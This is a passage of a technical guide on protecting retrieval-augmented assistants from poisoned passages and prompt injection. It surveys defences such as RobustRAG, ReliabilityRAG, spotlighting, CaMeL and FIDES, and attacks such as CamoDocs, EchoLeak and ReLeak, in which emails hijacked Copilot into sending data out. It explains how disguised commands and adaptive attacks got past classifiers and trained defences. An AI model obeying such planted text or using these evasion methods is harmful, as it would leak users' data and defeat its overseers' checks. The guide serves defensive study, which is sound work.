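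On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack. Its certified accuracy, the share of questions whose answers are guaranteed to stay correct, was 38%. Ordinary retrieval scored 69% without an attack and had no certified accuracy. The tests mainly assumed one planted passage among ten. RobustRAG cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG and hidden-instruction attacks from over 90% to about 10%, so it held up much better against known attacks than one would expect from its certified accuracy alone.

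The guarantee covers planted passages but not honest mistakes that several passages share. If seven customers copied one wrong forum post, the vote would confirm the wrong answer and the certificate would still be valid, so passages with a common origin have to share one vote here too. Useful honest passages must also outnumber the planted ones. Otherwise, Xiang and colleagues note, even a person couldn't reliably find the right answer from the passages alone.

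Keeping passages apart also hurts when an answer depends on several of them. One passage might trace error 47 to a sensor while another explains how to reset that sensor, and neither answers the customer's question alone. Pairing neighbouring passages can help, but ten passages then provide only five votes, so planted texts in three pairs can outvote the other two.

### Letting rank decide between consistent sets

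*ReliabilityRAG* keeps the separate answers but uses them only to choose passages. The model then reads the chosen passages together, which avoids reducing them to keywords. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, describe these steps:

1. Have the model answer from each passage separately, and drop the passages that don't help.
2. Use an NLI model to compare every pair of answers, and draw a line between two passages if their answers contradict each other.
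3. Find the largest set of passages with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, choose the one whose passages rank highest.
4. Give that set and the question to the model.

In the error 47 example, the seven passages that support A form the largest consistent set. After three replacements there are two sets of four, and the tie goes to the set that contains the top-ranked passage, so A still wins if the manual ranks first.

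Shen and colleagues defend using rank by pointing to web search, where attackers must overcome more than twenty years of work against manipulated rankings. Xiang and colleagues deliberately ignore rank because attackers can influence it. Each position suits its setting. In an index that ranks passages only by similarity, a planted passage may well come first and win the tie. The manufacturer should therefore order the passages by its own source weights before comparing them.

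The next table compares the methods when GPT-4o-mini is given ten passages, one of which contains a planted instruction. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions. The last three show scores out of 100 for writing biographies, a task with long answers.

| Method | No attack | Planted first | Planted tenth | Biography, no attack | Biography, planted first | Biography, planted tenth |
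|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost no performance without an attack, and its largest gain over RobustRAG is on the biographies, where reducing passages to keywords discards the most information. Its results are usually worse when the planted passage ranks first, as expected from its tie rule.

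If the NLI model never made a mistake and planted passages made up less than half of the total, ReliabilityRAG would select exactly the honest passages. The theorem for an imperfect NLI model covers attackers who control at most a fifth of the passages, and the probability of keeping every planted passage out approaches 1 only as the number of passages grows. The theorem gives no usable figure for ten passages, but Shen and colleagues also tested small sets.

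The theorem also requires the NLI model's error rates to stay below certain limits. If eight of ten passages are honest, one setting that meets the theorem's conditions requires the model to report a false contradiction between two honest answers less than 5% of the time, and to miss a contradiction between an honest answer and a planted one less than about 17% of the time. The limit on false contradictions gets stricter as the number of honest passages rises. The model that Shen and colleagues used was 91.2% accurate on an ordinary test and 70.2% on a deliberately hard one. Those figures combine all three of its verdicts, so they don't show whether it meets the conditions, but they give reason to doubt it.

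Twenty passages have only about a million subsets, so checking them all takes milliseconds, but the number of subsets doubles with each extra passage. For 50 passages, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs, favouring higher-ranked passages. They have the model answer from each pair, then look for the largest consistent set of pairs. On Natural Questions, accuracy declined gradually as the attacker's share of the passages rose to 40%.

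That result depends on where the planted passages ranked. The researchers placed them at the bottom of the list, and each passage has 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, so the bottom 20 of 50 passages share less than 4% of the total. An attacker who took the top 20 places would hold about 88% of the weight.

### Combining several kinds of check

In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) put three filters between the retriever and the model. The first embeds the 50 retrieved passages with a second embedding model, divides them into three groups and keeps the largest. The second drops passages whose opening words closely match the question. The third has a language model answer the question from memory, then drops any passage that clearly contradicts this answer, unless the passage shows signs of a genuine update.

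The first two filters add about 12 milliseconds. They cut the success rate of the ordinary PoisonedRAG attack from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Munir and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knows the design and defeats the second filter by rewording the question in the planted texts.

| Filters in use on Natural Questions | Success rate of the adaptive attacker | Correct answers under attack |
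|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | Not reported for this comparison |
| First and second | 32% | 43% |
| All three | 15% | 61% |

The third filter halved the attacker's success but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. For 10,000 questions a day, that is at least 44 hours of extra processing, so an application would have to reserve it for questions where a wrong answer does real harm. The filter also relies on what the model learned in training. When Munir and colleagues tested it on ten questions about events after the model's training, it abstained every time, which is correct but gives no protection. It would usually contribute nothing for the manufacturer's unpublished procedures.

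Munir and colleagues report several results that count against their own design. Replacing the second embedding model with the retriever's own made no clear difference, although they had expected an independent model to help. In a test with 30 questions, TrustRAG with its model check switched on did about as well as their design against the adaptive attacker. When only five passages were retrieved, attacks succeeded 85–93% of the time, because five are too few to group reliably. The simulated attacker knew the filters but not their settings, and nobody has yet tested the design against an attacker with full knowledge of it.

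TriShieldRAG has two layers after its admission screen, which failed against an attacker who knew the design. One re-ranks the retrieved passages by trust, based on their source labels and how well they agree with each other. The other compares answers from three language models made by different companies. On Natural Questions, neither layer made up for the failed screen. On HotpotQA, the same attacker succeeded 85% of the time against the full system and 86% of the time against no defence.

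Both later layers share a weakness because they work from the same retrieved passages. Mohanty and colleagues found that the three models' agreement could reach 0.96 while attacks succeeded almost 99% of the time. Three models that receive the same false passages will tend to repeat the same false answer, so the layers' failure rates can't be multiplied as if they were independent. RobustRAG gets independence by separating the passages, which doesn't require models from different companies.

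Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, first train the retriever to rank altered documents below the originals. They then test each remaining passage by leaving it out. The model answers once with all the passages and once without each of them, and the software computes:

score of passage i = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

sᵢ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage i, and ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty drops without passage i. The software removes the passage with the highest score. With five passages, the model runs six times instead of once.

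On Natural Questions, training the retriever left a 7.2% attack success rate when a tenth of the examples were poisoned, and the leave-one-out test brought it down to zero in every completed run. But the attack was weak, since keyword search with no defence also had a success rate of zero at most poisoning levels. The planted texts were rewritten copies of genuine documents, and Kumar and colleagues name a test against PoisonedRAG as the most important next step. Judging by its formula, the leave-one-out test may also miss two planted passages that make the same false claim, because leaving out either one changes nothing and both get low scores.

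### Are bad passages a minority?

Voting, the largest consistent set and TRIS's largest group all assume that most of the useful passages are honest. An attacker can break this assumption with a few planted passages, because these methods compare only the passages that were retrieved. In the earlier example, the manufacturer had eight honest passages about error 47. If five planted passages outrank them, the top ten contains only five honest ones and the vote is tied. If the application retrieves 13 passages, all eight honest ones are included and win by eight to five. Retrieving still more adds passages on other subjects, which don't affect the vote.

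Half may also be too high a limit when the model receives all the passages in one prompt. Mohanty and colleagues calculated that their system would be safe until planted passages reached 50% of the total, but they measured limits of 21% on Natural Questions and 25% and 56% on two other collections. Attacks already succeeded 13% of the time when one passage in five was planted, and 42% of the time when two were.

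Limiting each writer to one vote makes the assumption safer. If the manufacturer counts all forum posts from one account as one vote, an attacker needs five accounts to get five votes. If it counts the whole forum as one source, extra accounts don't help, but the comparison loses some accuracy when forum users have tested a fix independently.

### Do bad passages look different?

Question matching, fluency filters and clustering all look for marks that an attack leaves in the text or its embedding. Jung and colleagues built CamoDocs to remove them. It mixes false claims with genuine-sounding material and changes some words so that the planted texts lie further apart. The attacker needs no access to the application's models. In the following comparison on HotpotQA with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, each attack planted ten texts per question:

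| Defence | PoisonedRAG succeeds | CamoDocs succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Drop near-copies of the question | 7.6% | 75.2% |
| RobustRAG | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| Isolation Forest, a detector of unusual embeddings | 61.6% | 76.1% |
| A language model that screens passages | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| Reranking | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| TrustRAG | 8.2% | 29.1% |

RobustRAG failed against both attacks because ten planted texts usually broke the majority condition that its guarantee explicitly requires. The other defences rely more on signs that a text was planted, and all except reranking did clearly worse against CamoDocs than against the other attack. CamoDocs also worked on newer commercial models, succeeding 61.8% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over seven defences on HotpotQA.

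The attack was less successful with Llama, averaging 31.6% on Natural Questions and 24.7% on MS-MARCO, compared with PoisonedRAG's 41.9% and 42.9%, because texts that leave out the question are harder to retrieve. Its altered sentences can also read strangely, which a careful person might notice. A filter that looks for marks therefore still forces attackers to use weaker attacks, but the organisation shouldn't assume that a passage is trustworthy because the filter found nothing.

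### When only one document can hold the answer

The choice of method depends mainly on how many independent passages could answer the question.

| Kind of question | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A short fact that many independent sources state | Separate answers and a vote, as in RobustRAG | Sources that copied the same mistake |
| A longer answer that many sources cover | The largest consistent set, with passages ordered by source weight | Planted passages from a highly weighted source |
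| An answer spread over several passages | Restriction to trusted sources, then one prompt | A false passage within those sources |
| An answer that only one document can hold | A search of that document's source alone | An error in the document itself |

Comparison offers little protection when only one trusted passage answers the question. If only the manual contains the reset procedure for a new dishwasher, answering from each of ten passages separately gives one vote for the manual and nine responses with no answer. One planted passage ties the vote, and two win it. ReliabilityRAG's tie rule favors the manual over one planted passage if the manual ranks higher, but two planted passages that agree form the larger consistent set. GuardRAG ignores groups of two.

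RAGuard's formula could even remove the right passage. Without the manual, the answer changes from the correct procedure to "I don't know". If the similarity between those answers is 0.3, the manual scores 0.7 and the four irrelevant passages retrieved with it score about zero. The uncertainty term, which can raise a planted passage's score, can't lower a genuine one's, so the software removes the manual.

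The manufacturer should instead name the authoritative source for each such subject in advance, for instance the current manual for reset procedures and the signed contract for a supplier's prices. The application then searches only that source, checks the passage's signature and version, and answers from it alone. A forum post may prompt staff to review the manual, but it does not affect the answer. If the source contains no answer, the application should report that instead of searching the forums.

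This puts all the trust in one document, so a mistake or dishonest edit in it would reach every reader. The manufacturer should have a second person approve changes to those pages, which is practical for 12 staff writers but not for 50,000 customers.

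## Keeping retrieved text from acting as instructions

A passage can be accurate, unaltered and open to the reader, and still contain a command. In January 2025 Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw, which it called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from an employee's mailbox, files and chats. A stranger could send the employee an email containing instructions. Once Copilot retrieved the email, the model followed the instructions, gathered information the employee could read, and sent that information to an outside server, without the employee clicking on anything.

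### EchoLeak and ReLeak

In 2026 the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, found three more flaws of this kind in Copilot and named them ReLeak.

| | EchoLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to Microsoft | January 2025 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 |
| Patched | May 2025 | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |
| Published | 11 June 2025 | 3 December 2026 |
| Known exploitation | None | None |

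The first repair took more than one attempt. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* also dates the final patch to May. For ReLeak, Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* gives the report dates, and Infosecurity Magazine gives the patch dates.

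Microsoft said that EchoLeak had not affected its customers, and Cato knew of no customers whom ReLeak had affected. The public record of EchoLeak, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes an assessment that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, made three days after publication, which lists exploitation as "none". In the same record, Microsoft scores the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5, partly because the database counted only damage within the flawed component.

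Copilot's permission check worked, and the assistant collected only what the employee was entitled to read. The design failed because it relied on the model to treat an email as material to work on rather than as instructions, whoever had sent it. Cato's report, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), found that Copilot treated retrieved content "as authority over its actions". Copilot had rejected a blunt command but followed the same request when it looked like a routine part of the user's task.

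In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison describes the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The dishwasher manufacturer's public support assistant lacks private data, so a planted command can do little more than spoil an answer. The manufacturer's staff assistant would have all three if it could search supplier contracts, process customers' tickets and send email.

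### Marking the retrieved text

The cheapest defence changes only the prompt. Spotlighting, which Microsoft's researchers introduced in March 2024, alters the retrieved text so that the model can recognise it, and adds an instruction not to obey anything in it. Microsoft (2025) describes three modes:

| Mode | What happens to the passage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | The application puts a random marker before and after it | << Hold the start button >> |
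| Datamarking | The application puts a special character between all the words | Hold^the^start^button |
| Encoding | The application converts the whole passage into a code that the model can read | Ubyq gur fgneg ohggba |

The marker in the first mode has to be random because a writer who knew it could type the closing marker and continue as if the passage had ended. Datamarking avoids that problem by marking every gap between words. The encoded example moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so a command written in plain English inside the passage would no longer look like one. However, the model has to decode the text before it can answer, and a small model may do this badly.

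Spotlighting is now part of Microsoft's Prompt Shields product. The UK National Cyber Security Centre also accepts that marking outside text helps, and David C says that even simple tags around it can make an attack harder. A similar method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the retrieved text so that the prompt ends with the legitimate task.

The application can't force the model to respect any of these marks.

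### Training models to rank their instructions

Developers can also train a model to rank the parts of a prompt by authority. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and retrieved text has no authority. The training uses examples in which a passage contains a command, and it rewards the model for continuing with the original task.

In StruQ, a 2024 design, the application puts the request in one field and the retrieved passages in another, and the developers train the model to follow only the request field. Meta SecAlign is a model trained with a later version of this idea. Its developers used pairs of replies to train it to prefer the one that ignores the planted command. They reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools to complete tasks while some of the data contains hostile instructions.

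A separate field for retrieved text doesn't fully separate it from instructions, because the model still receives everything as one sequence of tokens and relies on training to distinguish which part to obey. *ASIDE* proposes changing the model's internals, which would make this distinction easier to learn, but the protection would still depend on the model applying it correctly.

### What happened when attackers adapted

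Nasr and colleagues tested these methods with attacks tuned against each one. In their automatic attack, a program proposes planted texts, tries them on the defended system, scores how close each came to succeeding, and has a language model rewrite the best ones for the next round. Another version also retrains the attacking model as it learns what works.

On AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had held the success rate to as low as 1%. The adaptive results were very different:

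| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the retrieved text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted commands | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
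| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The attack worked against StruQ in every case Nasr and colleagues tried, mostly by imitating instructions from the developer. Texts that got past spotlighting and sandwiching often presented the hostile action as a step the user's task required. Repeating the task doesn't prevent this, because the model treats the hostile action as part of it. ReLeak used the same kind of disguise on a commercial product a year later.

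The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, since Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for different methods. They also describe spotlighting as the use of delimiters, so their spotlighting result applies less directly to datamarking and encoding.

Unlike many real attackers, theirs could repeatedly test texts on the defended system, with plenty of computing power, and see the classifiers' confidence scores. A supplier who slips one PDF into a private index gets no such feedback. But anyone can question a public support assistant, and an attacker targeting a product sold to thousands of companies can buy a copy to practise on. Aim's researchers spent about three months examining Copilot before they found EchoLeak, and in 2026 Cato used AI agents to write and test the hostile emails.

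Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition in which more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. On a selected set of cases, the participants together broke every one, while automatic search broke 69%. Microsoft held a similar contest in which more than 800 people tried to attack an email assistant, and released over 370,000 of their prompts. The collection is useful for finding weak defences, but it is fixed, so a defence that blocks every prompt in it may still fail against new attacks.

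### Screening pages before the prompt

A screen removes a suspicious passage before the model receives it. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, built one for search results and published it in November. An injected command can only work if its page ranks high enough to reach the prompt, so their score combines signs of a planted instruction with signs that somebody manipulated the ranking:

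1. The retriever returns its 100 best pages for the question.
2. For each page, the software computes r, its relevance to the question; a, the evidence of search abuse, such as a title stuffed with the words of the question; and i, how much its text resembles an instruction.
3. It combines them into a risk score between 0 and 1: s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir).
4. It skips every page with a score above 0.974 and passes on the first ten of the rest, in their original order.

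The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the software learns b and the five β weights from examples. The products ar and ir let a warning sign count for more on a relevant page. If i is 0.8, ir is 0.72 for a page with a relevance of 0.9 and 0.08 for one with a relevance of 0.1. Zhou and colleagues did not test the score without the products under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether they help.

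The researchers chose the limit of 0.974 so that the screen would remove at most 0.5% of legitimate pages in a set held back for tuning. The test used 300 questions on a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. For each question, they made four malicious pages, each built in a different way to rank highly, which gave 1,200 cases for each search method.

| Search method | Hostile page in the top ten, no screen | Hostile page in the top ten, with screen | Honest pages removed |
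|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.59% |
| Statistical word associations (LSA) | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.65% |
| Both combined | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.62% |

When nobody was attacking, ranking quality fell by at most 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Either warning sign alone did worse than the full score. Screening only for instructions left 42% of hostile pages in the results. Screening only for search abuse caught about as many hostile pages as the full score but lowered ranking quality by 0.11.

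An attacker who plants many pages will probably get at least one past a screen that stops five out of six. If ten hostile pages each had a 15.8% chance of getting through, independently of each other, at least one would succeed 82% of the time. The screen was weakest against commands that look like ordinary questions. With the combined search, half of the pages that carried a request about sentiment stayed in the top ten.

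Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their tests. All four methods of building a hostile page also appeared in the training data, and no attacker adapted to the score. None of the three search methods uses the learned embeddings that most current indexes rely on. The main tests measured whether pages reached the model, not whether the model obeyed them. In a follow-up with 104 hostile pages, the screen removed 83, but the two small models showed no confirmed case of obeying a page even without the screen, so the test couldn't show a reduction in successful attacks.

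For the manufacturer, wrongly flagging legitimate pages is the larger worry. Scientific abstracts rarely contain instructions, but manuals are full of instructions to the customer, such as "hold the start button for ten seconds." A detector tuned on abstracts would probably flag many more legitimate passages in manuals. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.62%, an assistant that handles 10,000 questions a day with ten passages each would drop about 620 legitimate passages daily. The search can usually find a replacement, unless only one passage contains the procedure.

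Classifiers such as Prompt Shields also try to detect instructions in retrieved text, but they don't use the ranking. Copilot had such a classifier, and both EchoLeak and ReLeak got past it. Nasr and colleagues still consider these detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. David C is warier of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword a command.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

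Microsoft calls marking, training and screening probabilistic defences, because they make an attack less likely without ruling it out. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails even if the model follows the injected instructions, and it must be implemented in ordinary software outside the model. Microsoft advises developers to assume that injection will happen and to contain it.

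David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. For example, a stranger who emails the manufacturer has no right to open supplier contracts, so an assistant that has just processed the stranger's email shouldn't be able to open them either.

One way to apply the rule is to split the work between two models. A reader model receives the outside text but has no tools, so it can't search, send or change anything. It returns only fields with fixed forms. Ordinary software checks these fields before passing them to the second model, which has tools. Suppose the manufacturer's reader returns an error code from a list of 60 and a yes or no on whether the machine is leaking. Whatever a customer writes in a ticket, only 120 results can pass the check, and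 none of them is a command. The customer can still cause a wrong result, such as a false report of a leak. Adding a free-text field, such as a summary, would undo the protection because the field could contain a command.

Fixed fields work better for sorting tickets than for answering questions, because explaining a reset procedure requires the manual's wording. For question answering, the software can instead let the text through and keep track of it.

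CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, sets the plan before any outside text arrives. One model turns the user's request into a short program, and another model, which has no tools, extracts the values the program needs. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks that record before each action. Hostile text can supply a bad value, but it can't add a step. David C calls CaMeL one of the first major publications on stopping injection through design.

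FIDES, from a paper by Costa and colleagues, labels the data and leaves the planning to the model. Microsoft released a version for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building assistants, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes two labels for every piece of content. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label is public, private or, for the most sensitive personal data, user identity. When an assistant has read several pieces, the strictest label on each scale applies to everything that follows, as in the earlier rule for text that the model writes.

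Each tool declares what it accepts, and the framework compares that with the current labels before the tool runs.

### One request through a labelled system

Suppose an employee of the manufacturer asks the assistant to summarise a forum thread about error 47 and post a reply there. One post in the thread contains a hidden or visible command to look up a supplier's contract and publish the prices. The forum tool accepts only public content, and the tool that edits the manual does not act on anything untrusted.

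| Step | Labels after the step | What the framework does |
|---|---|---|
| The staff member makes the request | Trusted, public | Nothing to check |
| The assistant opens the thread | Untrusted, public | Allows it |
| The model follows the planted command and opens the contract | Untrusted, private | Allows it, because the staff member may read the contract |
| The model tries to post the prices on the forum | Unchanged | Blocks the post, because private content is in play |
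| The model tries to change the manual instead | Unchanged | Blocks the edit, because untrusted content is in play |

The attack misled the model from the third step on, but the prices never left the company. The framework doesn't need to detect the attack, since it would block the same post even if the staff member had opened the contract for a good reason.

FIDES is stricter than this by default. It replaces outside text with a reference number, so the main model never receives that text. It sends any question about the text to a reader model without tools, and treats the reader's answer as untrusted too. The main model can't follow a command it never receives, but the reader's summary can still contain a false repair tip.

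Labels protect only the actions that pass through the check. ReLeak sent data out through Microsoft's own services, and TechRadar reports that the restrictions in place after EchoLeak covered the browser but not every service behind Copilot. A company that adds labels therefore has to find every component that can contact the outside world, including programs that process a file after the assistant has finished with it.

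### What the restrictions cost

Microsoft lists several drawbacks of FIDES but does not measure how many tasks an assistant still completes with it. Each tool call takes a little longer, and the stricter setting adds a second model, which gives the main model summaries in place of the original text. Labels also persist, so once an untrusted thread enters the conversation, the rest of the session is labeled untrusted unless somebody removes the thread. A harmless request later on can then fail for a reason the user has forgotten.

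Suppose, as an invented example, that staff make 200 requests a day. Of these, 120 only ask for information, 50 ask for a draft based on a customer's message, and 30 ask the assistant to update a record after reading one. If the record tool refuses untrusted content, the assistant completes 170 requests, or 85%. If the manufacturer lets the record tool accept an error code that the software has checked against the list, and 20 of the 30 updates need nothing else, the share rises to 95%. A customer could then cause the wrong code to be entered, but this is a smaller risk than letting the customer's text decide which record to change.

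FIDES can also turn a refusal into a request for approval. In the example, that would mean 30 prompts a day without the checked codes and ten with them. Microsoft concedes that these prompts are coarse, and a person who has already approved 25 harmless updates may not read the next prompt carefully.

The current version of FIDES treats data from a tool with no label as trusted and public, so a missing label weakens security. If a developer connects a new forum and forgets the label, FIDES treats every post there as the company's own text. Microsoft is asking for opinions on reversing that default. An organisation with a trust map can avoid the problem by copying each passage's source tier and readers from its signed provenance record into the two labels, and treating anything without a record as untrusted and private.

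The manufacturer's support index would still be a problem because outsiders wrote 96% of it, so almost any search leaves the session untrusted. Staff who want the assistant to act on the manual need a search that covers only the manual.

### Whether models can learn the difference

David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the flaw that lets retrieved text act as instructions. He sees marking, training and detection as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one internally. He advises developers to limit the damage, log failed tool calls that may show an attacker practising, and drop the project if it can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also worries about repeating the history of SQL injection, which appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. It took about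 a decade of breaches before safer defaults made it rare.

One argument for relying on better-trained models is that models have already improved. The Copilot that Cato attacked refused a direct command, and Microsoft describes modern models as good at resisting obvious ones. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim, told Goldman that the long-term fix could be models that separate trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly, or mandatory guardrails around the models. Nasr and colleagues cite research on image classifiers that gives some support for better training. Training on a fixed collection of attacks failed there too, but training that kept searching for new attacks made classifiers robust, though only against the range of attacks it searched. The range of possible text attacks is enormous, and nobody has shown that the method works for text.

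EchoLeak and ReLeak fit both accounts. Models improved between the two, and attackers had to disguise their instructions better, but an attack could still arrive in a stranger's email. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress" had followed the first discovery. For an assistant that can send email or change records, I would not rely much on that improvement, and software outside the model has to limit what the assistant can do.

 

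Those limits don't protect the answer itself. If a forum post tells the model to recommend a certain brand of pump, the model can comply without using a tool or breaking a label rule, because the assistant is meant to write recommendations on public subjects. The manufacturer depends on the model to ignore the command, on the marks and screens that make this more likely, and on any checks it runs on the answer before a customer sees it.

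## Checking answers against their sources and removing bad documents

A language model can misread an accurate passage, attach the wrong link or add a sentence that no passage contains. An application can catch many of these errors by comparing the answer with the passages before showing it to the reader.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

1. Split the answer into claims that can each be true or false alone, replacing words such as "it" with what they refer to.
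2. Find the passage that the answer cites for each claim. Use the text in the index, because the live page may have changed.
3. Test whether the passage supports the claim, using an entailment check, a language model or a person.
4. Delete or rewrite the claims that fail, or have the model answer again.

Suppose a customer asks the dishwasher manufacturer's support assistant about error 47, and the answer makes four claims.

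| Claim in the answer | What the cited passage contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error 47 points to the water sensor | "Error 47: water sensor fault" | Supported |
| Holding the start button clears error 47 | A customer's report that this cleared error 74 | Not supported |
| The warranty covers the whole repair | "The warranty covers parts for two years" | Only partly supported |
| The repair takes an hour | No citation | Unsupported |

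One of the three citations fully supports its claim, and one of the four claims has full support. An application should track both shares, because a model that cited a source only for its safest sentence would score perfectly on the first and badly on the second.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can cause errors. If the answer says that repair is free "for machines under two years old" and the software drops that condition, the check tests a claim that isn't in the answer.

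Automatic support tests also make mistakes. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) used the model from Self-RAG to mark the passages that supported a known wrong answer. In five attacks that push a false answer, the model also marked 72–94% of the harmless passages on Natural Questions and 22–33% on HotpotQA. Self-RAG's model was not built for this task, but an application that relied on a test like this would let many bad citations through.

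### Support and origin

A cited passage can support a claim without being its source. For example, the model may have learned a reset procedure in training and then cited a manual page that happens to agree. It may also take a claim from a forum post and cite the manual. Comparing the claim with the cited passage can reveal the forum case if the manual disagrees, but it can't reveal that a claim came from training if the manual agrees.

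A leave-one-out test like RAGuard's can check whether a claim came from a particular passage. If the claim disappears when the model runs without that passage, the claim probably depended on it.

Asking the model which passages it used takes less computation but is less reliable. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on answers that planted passages had changed. The model's explanations left out 17–33% of the planted passages in two versions of the PoisonedRAG attack, but at most 1.6% when the planted text contained an explicit instruction.

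### How often assistants cite correctly

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured support claim by claim. Its software, SourceCheckup, put 800 medical questions to seven widely used models and examined about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50–90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The figures for responses are much higher because a single unsupported statement keeps a response from counting as fully supported.

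For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists judge more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers and major factual errors in 20%.

*AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, 2025) tested eight search assistants by giving them excerpts from 200 news articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. The assistants answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken URLs.

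These assistants searched the open web, and their makers have replaced many of the models since. An assistant with a private index can avoid broken addresses by copying each link from the passage's record instead of letting the model write it. The assistant can still attach a real link to a claim the page doesn't support.

### What a reader can judge from a link

A citation check, like Giri and colleagues' entailment test, doesn't examine whether the cited passage is true, so a planted passage passes when the model repeats it accurately. If a planted review blames error 47 on the pump and the answer cites the review for that claim, the answer passes even if the claim is false.

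| A reader who opens the link can judge | The link alone doesn't show |
|---|---|
| Whether the page exists | Whether the model used it |
| Whether it contains the claim | Whether the claim is true |
| Who appears to have published it | Whether that name is genuine |
| What it contains today | What it contained when the indexer copied it |

A reader also can't see the passages that the answer didn't cite. If four manual passages list the sensor as the cause of a fault and one customer review lists the pump, a link to the review doesn't show the disagreement. The application can show the indexed text beside the link, with a note when other retrieved passages conflict with it. It can also show the source type from its own provenance record, such as "customer review", which is more useful to most readers than a web address.

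### What to record for tracing

Someone will eventually report a wrong answer that passed every check. To find the cause, staff need to know what the model received, but repeating the search may return different passages if the index has changed.

Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, describe a log with four parts:

- the ranked list of retrieved passages, with their identifiers
- the passages that the application actually put in the prompt
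- the complete prompt and the complete answer
- the position of each passage within the prompt

The manufacturer should also log the time, the model's version, the reader's account and the identifiers of any saved memories. These logs contain customers' questions and restricted passages, so they need the same access rules as the index.

With this log, Cui and Liu's system blanks out parts of the original prompt and reruns the model. It tests up to five passages, then up to five sentences in the most influential passage, then up to 12 shorter phrases, and keeps narrowing the best phrase. In their example, one passage correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, another explains that Sydney isn't the capital, and a third claims that it is. The model answers "Sydney". Blanking out the third passage has the greatest effect, and the search narrows to the false sentence in it.

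The system reports two stretches of text, one that contains the wrong answer and one whose removal changes the model's output. They can differ because text that supports an answer isn't always where the model got it. If another planted passage still produces a wrong answer, the system keeps the first stretch blank and searches again, for up to three rounds by default.

Finding the sentence matters because deleting a whole passage can also delete correct text. However, the method examines only the passages in the original prompt, so it won't find a planted passage that ranked sixth and would enter the prompt once staff remove another.

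### RAGForensics

Two systems, developed by largely the same team, examine documents further down the ranking. Their papers are two of the four defence papers that Xu and colleagues class as mainly protecting the collection.

RAGForensics, the system in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, needs the question, the wrong answer, the index and a language model to act as judge. It doesn't need access to the internals of any model. For an application that passes on five passages, it works as follows:

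1. Retrieve the five best passages for the question.
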